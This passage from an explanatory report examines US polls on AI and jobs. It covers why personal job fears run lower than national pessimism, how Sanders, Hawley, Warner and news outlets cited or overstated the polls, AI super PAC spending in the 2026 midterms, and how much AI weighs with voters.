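| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% expect fewer opportunities | 30% concerned about own job | 40 |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June 2026 | 67% expect AI to make work worse | 6% expect AI to replace own job | 61 |
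| EIG, August 2025 (not about AI) | 58% say good jobs are hard to find | 51% say the same for themselves | 7 |

### Why personal fear is lower

Different wording explains part of the gap, especially in the Ipsos survey. The general statement combined job losses with pressure to be more productive, and respondents had to choose between it and a single favorable alternative. The personal question offered milder harms as separate answers, and 12% thought AI would make some of their tasks harder, while another 12% thought it would make their job less satisfying. Adding these to the 6% who expected AI to replace them brings the share expecting some harm to their own job to 30%. This narrows the gap from 61 points to 37, about the same as Quinnipiac's.

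Pew's two questions are a better match because both offered "fewer", "more", little difference and "not sure" as answers, and Pew asked them only two months apart. Leaving out workers who had not heard of workplace AI raises the personal figure from 32% to 39%, still 25 points below the national figure. The questions differed in other ways, such as time frame (20 years versus "the long run"), but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

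People may also believe that they are safer than others. The EIG survey is a good test of this because it used the same wording to ask how hard it was for respondents and for others to find a good job with good pay. Of the respondents, 51% thought it was hard for themselves, 54% for people in their community and 58% for American workers in general. A bias of seven points, the difference between the first and last figures, would explain only about a fifth of the gap in the Quinnipiac polls, although the bias could be larger when people judge their risk from AI.

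Much of the remaining gap between people's predictions for the country and for their own jobs need not reflect a mistake. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created none, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the 90% of workers who had thought their own job was safe. National questions cover whether the total number of jobs will fall, not by how much. Even Amodei's worst case, 20% unemployment, would leave four in five people in the labor force employed.

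If the 18% of employees who thought they would probably lose their job to technology within five years were all correct, almost one in five existing jobs would disappear. That would be a major upheaval, although many of those workers might find other jobs.

It is harder to tell whether workers judge their own risk realistically. Fear is higher among frequent users of AI and in organizations that have adopted it, and it has risen most clearly among graduates, who do more of the kind of work language models can do. This suggests that people are responding to what AI can do in their jobs. Differences by income fit this explanation less well. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that roughly half of workers earning $100,000 or more used AI at least a few times a month, compared with about a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000. Yet in Pew's 2024 survey, lower-income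 workers were the most pessimistic about their own opportunities. They may have less to fall back on, or may expect the benefits of AI to go to others.

The gap between pessimism about the job market and worry about one's own job is largest among young people. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born between 1997 and 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But only 26% of Generation Z were concerned about their own job, compared with 34% of millennials, according to Briefly's *30% of Americans worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete*. With 800 employed respondents of all ages, that eight-point difference could be chance. Still, Generation Z's greater pessimism about the job market clearly did not come with an equal increase in worry about their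 current jobs.

One reason may be that only 21% of employed members of Generation Z used AI at work, compared with 37% of millennials. Another possible reason is that Quinnipiac's figure on workers' own jobs excludes people without work, including any who are jobless because of the weaker hiring of young people that payroll records show.

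## How politicians, campaigners, companies and the press used the polls

In May 2025, Steve Bannon predicted that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. He argued in Axios' *A white-collar bloodbath* that nobody was considering what AI would do to administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30. He cited no poll, but he could have cited Quinnipiac's from April, which found that 56% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities. That result did not show whether any of them would vote on the issue.

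For the rest of 2025, the main Senate documents on AI and jobs relied on Amodei's forecast and on companies' statements about their plans. By 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was also quoting polls.

### The Senate and the White House in 2025

The Senate's vote on state AI laws had little to do with polls about jobs. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a ban on such laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. More than 260 state legislators had signed a letter against the ban, according to Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025). The passage the staff quote from the letter defends state laws on consumer transparency, government purchasing, patients and artists, and doesn't mention polls or unemployment. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came about six weeks after the vote, too late to influence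 it.

The White House kept trying to limit state laws by other means. Its AI Action Plan, also from July, proposed cutting AI-related federal funding for states with "burdensome" rules. An executive order then called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) said this framework could conflict with state laws and with bills in Congress. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reported that Trump had renewed his call to stop states from regulating AI. In the August poll, most adults, including most Republicans, opposed fewer restrictions. But the poll did not include a choice between federal and state rules, which was the point in dispute.

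In their report of 6 October 2025, Sanders's aides on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee warned that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years. The aides gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a federal list of 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations and asked it to rate how far machines could take over each task. They gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, converted the ratings into a percentage of jobs lost in each occupation, and multiplied that by the number of people employed in it. The figure therefore rests on a language model's ratings of task descriptions and does not account for costs, demand or new kinds of work. The aides acknowledged the method's "inherent limitations".

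Sanders's report cites no poll of the public, but it does cite a World Economic Forum survey of employers, in which 40% planned to shrink their workforce because of AI. It also cites Amodei's forecast twice, the second time presenting Axios's paraphrase as a direct quotation from him. Axios's *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described Democrats as "centering" the harm to workers in the debate over regulation. Sanders also addressed conservatives in an article published with Fox News the day he released the report, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*.

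The report's many proposals included a 32-hour week, a tax on robots, and a rule that companies must say when automation causes layoffs. A month later, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) proposed a similar rule. Their *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), introduced on 5 November, would make major companies and federal agencies disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor for a public report.

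Neither sponsor's main argument relied on public opinion. Mark Warner said in his Senate office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) that "good policy starts with good data." Josh Hawley said in his Senate office's *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) that "experts project" unemployment could reach 10–20% in the next five years. Those are Amodei's numbers, and "experts" makes one executive's forecast sound like a common view.

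Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign of concern "on both sides of the aisle". The August poll found the same bipartisan concern among the public, but it did not measure support for requiring companies to report layoffs.

Trump said little about fears that AI would take jobs. Axios called him "quiet on the job risks from AI" in May, and the technology site Built In reported that he had made no public statement on the Hawley-Warner bill. Some of his officials presented AI as a way to manage with fewer workers. According to the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI and better computer systems would keep the IRS running after it cut 11% of its staff.

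### Polls as arguments for regulation

In his *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders called on Congress to act and cited Quinnipiac's findings that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs and 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. He reported both figures accurately, and the second supports his general case for more regulation. The poll is weaker evidence that most workers felt personally threatened, because only 30% of employed adults were concerned about AI making their own job obsolete.

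In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, from his Senate office, Bernie Sanders cited a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats. It found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year. Sanders presented the second result as evidence that Americans "see what is coming", but his description of it does not mention AI, so it could include people who expected a recession or trouble at their employer.

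Working Families Power, a progressive group, commissioned a poll from Justice Research Group, which surveyed just over 2,500 working-class voters. Of these, 73% were worried about AI causing job losses in the US, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, close to the 71% that Ipsos found among all adults. However, the poll's figure for personal risk was much higher than those from independent pollsters, largely because its question covered more people.

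| Poll | Pollster or sponsor | Whose job or experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June 2026 | Progressive group | Own job | 6% expect AI to replace it |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Independent | Own job | 18% think technology likely to eliminate it within five years |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Independent | Own job | 30% concerned about AI making it obsolete |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | Independent | Own or a household member's | 53% worried about AI |
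| Blue Rose Research | Democratic firm | Own or a family member's | 56% concerned about job loss in the next year |
| Justice Research Group | Progressive group | Own or that of people close to them | 62% concerned about AI affecting them |

The polls also differ in whether they asked about expectations or concerns, and Justice Research Group interviewed only working-class voters. Even so, all three questions that included other people produced majorities, and none of the three about the respondent's own job did. The wording matters more here than the sponsor, since the lowest figure also comes from a poll for a progressive group.

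Common Dreams, a progressive news site, suggested that the Working Families Power findings could strengthen the case for vigorous regulation. The findings show that many working-class voters were worried, but they are weak evidence that 62% expected to lose their own jobs.

### How news reports changed the meaning

Reuters overstated the results of its August 2025 poll. Lange and Alper began their report by saying that Americans were "deeply concerned" that AI could put "swaths of the country" out of work permanently. In the poll, 71% of respondents were concerned, but only 30% were very concerned, and Ipsos had asked about "too many people", not "swaths of the country". The article did note that there were few signs of mass unemployment.

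*‘Slow this thing down’*, a news report from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, covers a talk that Sanders gave to students. It states that "polling has found Americans are deeply concerned" alongside his warnings about tens of millions of lost jobs.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 53% of adults worried AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Reuters mentioned households in its headline, but Daily Caller News Foundation's *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They’ll Lose Their Jobs To AI* (June 2026) mentioned them only in its opening sentence. A later sentence described 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans as "worried about losing jobs to AI". The American Bazaar's headline about over 50% of Americans fearing job loss also left out households. The word "now" in the Daily Caller headline suggests a recent increase, which the poll could not show because the question was new.

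The error makes a large difference, because Quinnipiac had found three months earlier that 30% of employed adults were concerned about their own jobs. The Daily Caller News Foundation offers its articles free to other publishers, so a wrong headline can easily spread beyond its own site.

### The 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules to override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network,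 Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote against regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

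The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Its article *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the committees were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Committees linked to it supported her with $4.8 million by Stan's count, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In Kansas a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, paid for an ad that praised AI and warned that politicians such as Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican the group supported also lost, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election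 goes sideways* (White, 2026).

Neither the slogan nor White's description of the ad mentions employment. Voters showed their hostility to AI most clearly over data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. In the Ohio Senate race, people who opposed a data center in their community voted for the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown, according to exit polls from CBS News (2026). That does not prove that the issue decided their votes, because people who already favored Democrats may have been more likely to oppose data centers.

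The results also don't clearly show whether voters favored AI regulation. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the industry's spending fight lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. That may reflect a general swing to the Democrats more than any candidate's position on AI. Some supporters of regulation won, including Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado's 8th district after Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent. Bannon's issue had reached national campaigns two years early, but the best-documented disputes were about buildings and safety rules, not jobs.

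### How much the issue weighs with voters

AI ranked well below more familiar issues in 2026. In an October survey of 1,119 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Respondents could name several issues, so they did not have to leave out another issue to include AI.

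AI faced even more competition from other issues when voters had to pick just one. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, leaving roughly 30% for all other issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in a Pew survey called the economy very important to their vote.

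These rankings support the view that worry about AI and jobs is broad but not intense. So does Pew's finding from June 2025 that only 9% of people who rated AI's risks as high gave job loss as their main reason. However, the lists treat AI and the economy as separate issues, so a voter who fears losing a job to AI could choose "the economy", and the polls cannot show how many did. An issue that matters to a third of adults can also decide a close election if the parties disagree about it.

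People who want the government to act can point to majorities in both parties. In its August 2025 release, Ipsos placed the 71% who were worried about permanent job loss next to the 61% who wanted regulation to ensure economic stability. From these figures alone, the share of respondents who held both views could be anywhere from 32% to 61%. Slightly more respondents, 68%, wanted regulation for public safety than for economic stability.

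Polls that mention a drawback are stronger evidence of support for regulation, because it is easy to favor regulation when people see no drawback. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed its development. This suggests more than a mild preference, but the question was about safety, and the drawback it mentioned was slower development, not higher prices or taxes.

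Support for a particular jobs policy is much harder to find in these polls. A worried voter could favor Sanders's robot tax, Hawley and Warner's layoff reports, Amodei's token tax or none of them. A robot tax would discourage automation or pay for its effects, while layoff reports would only measure those effects. To find out which measure people prefer, pollsters would need to describe each one, say who would pay for it and ask people to choose.
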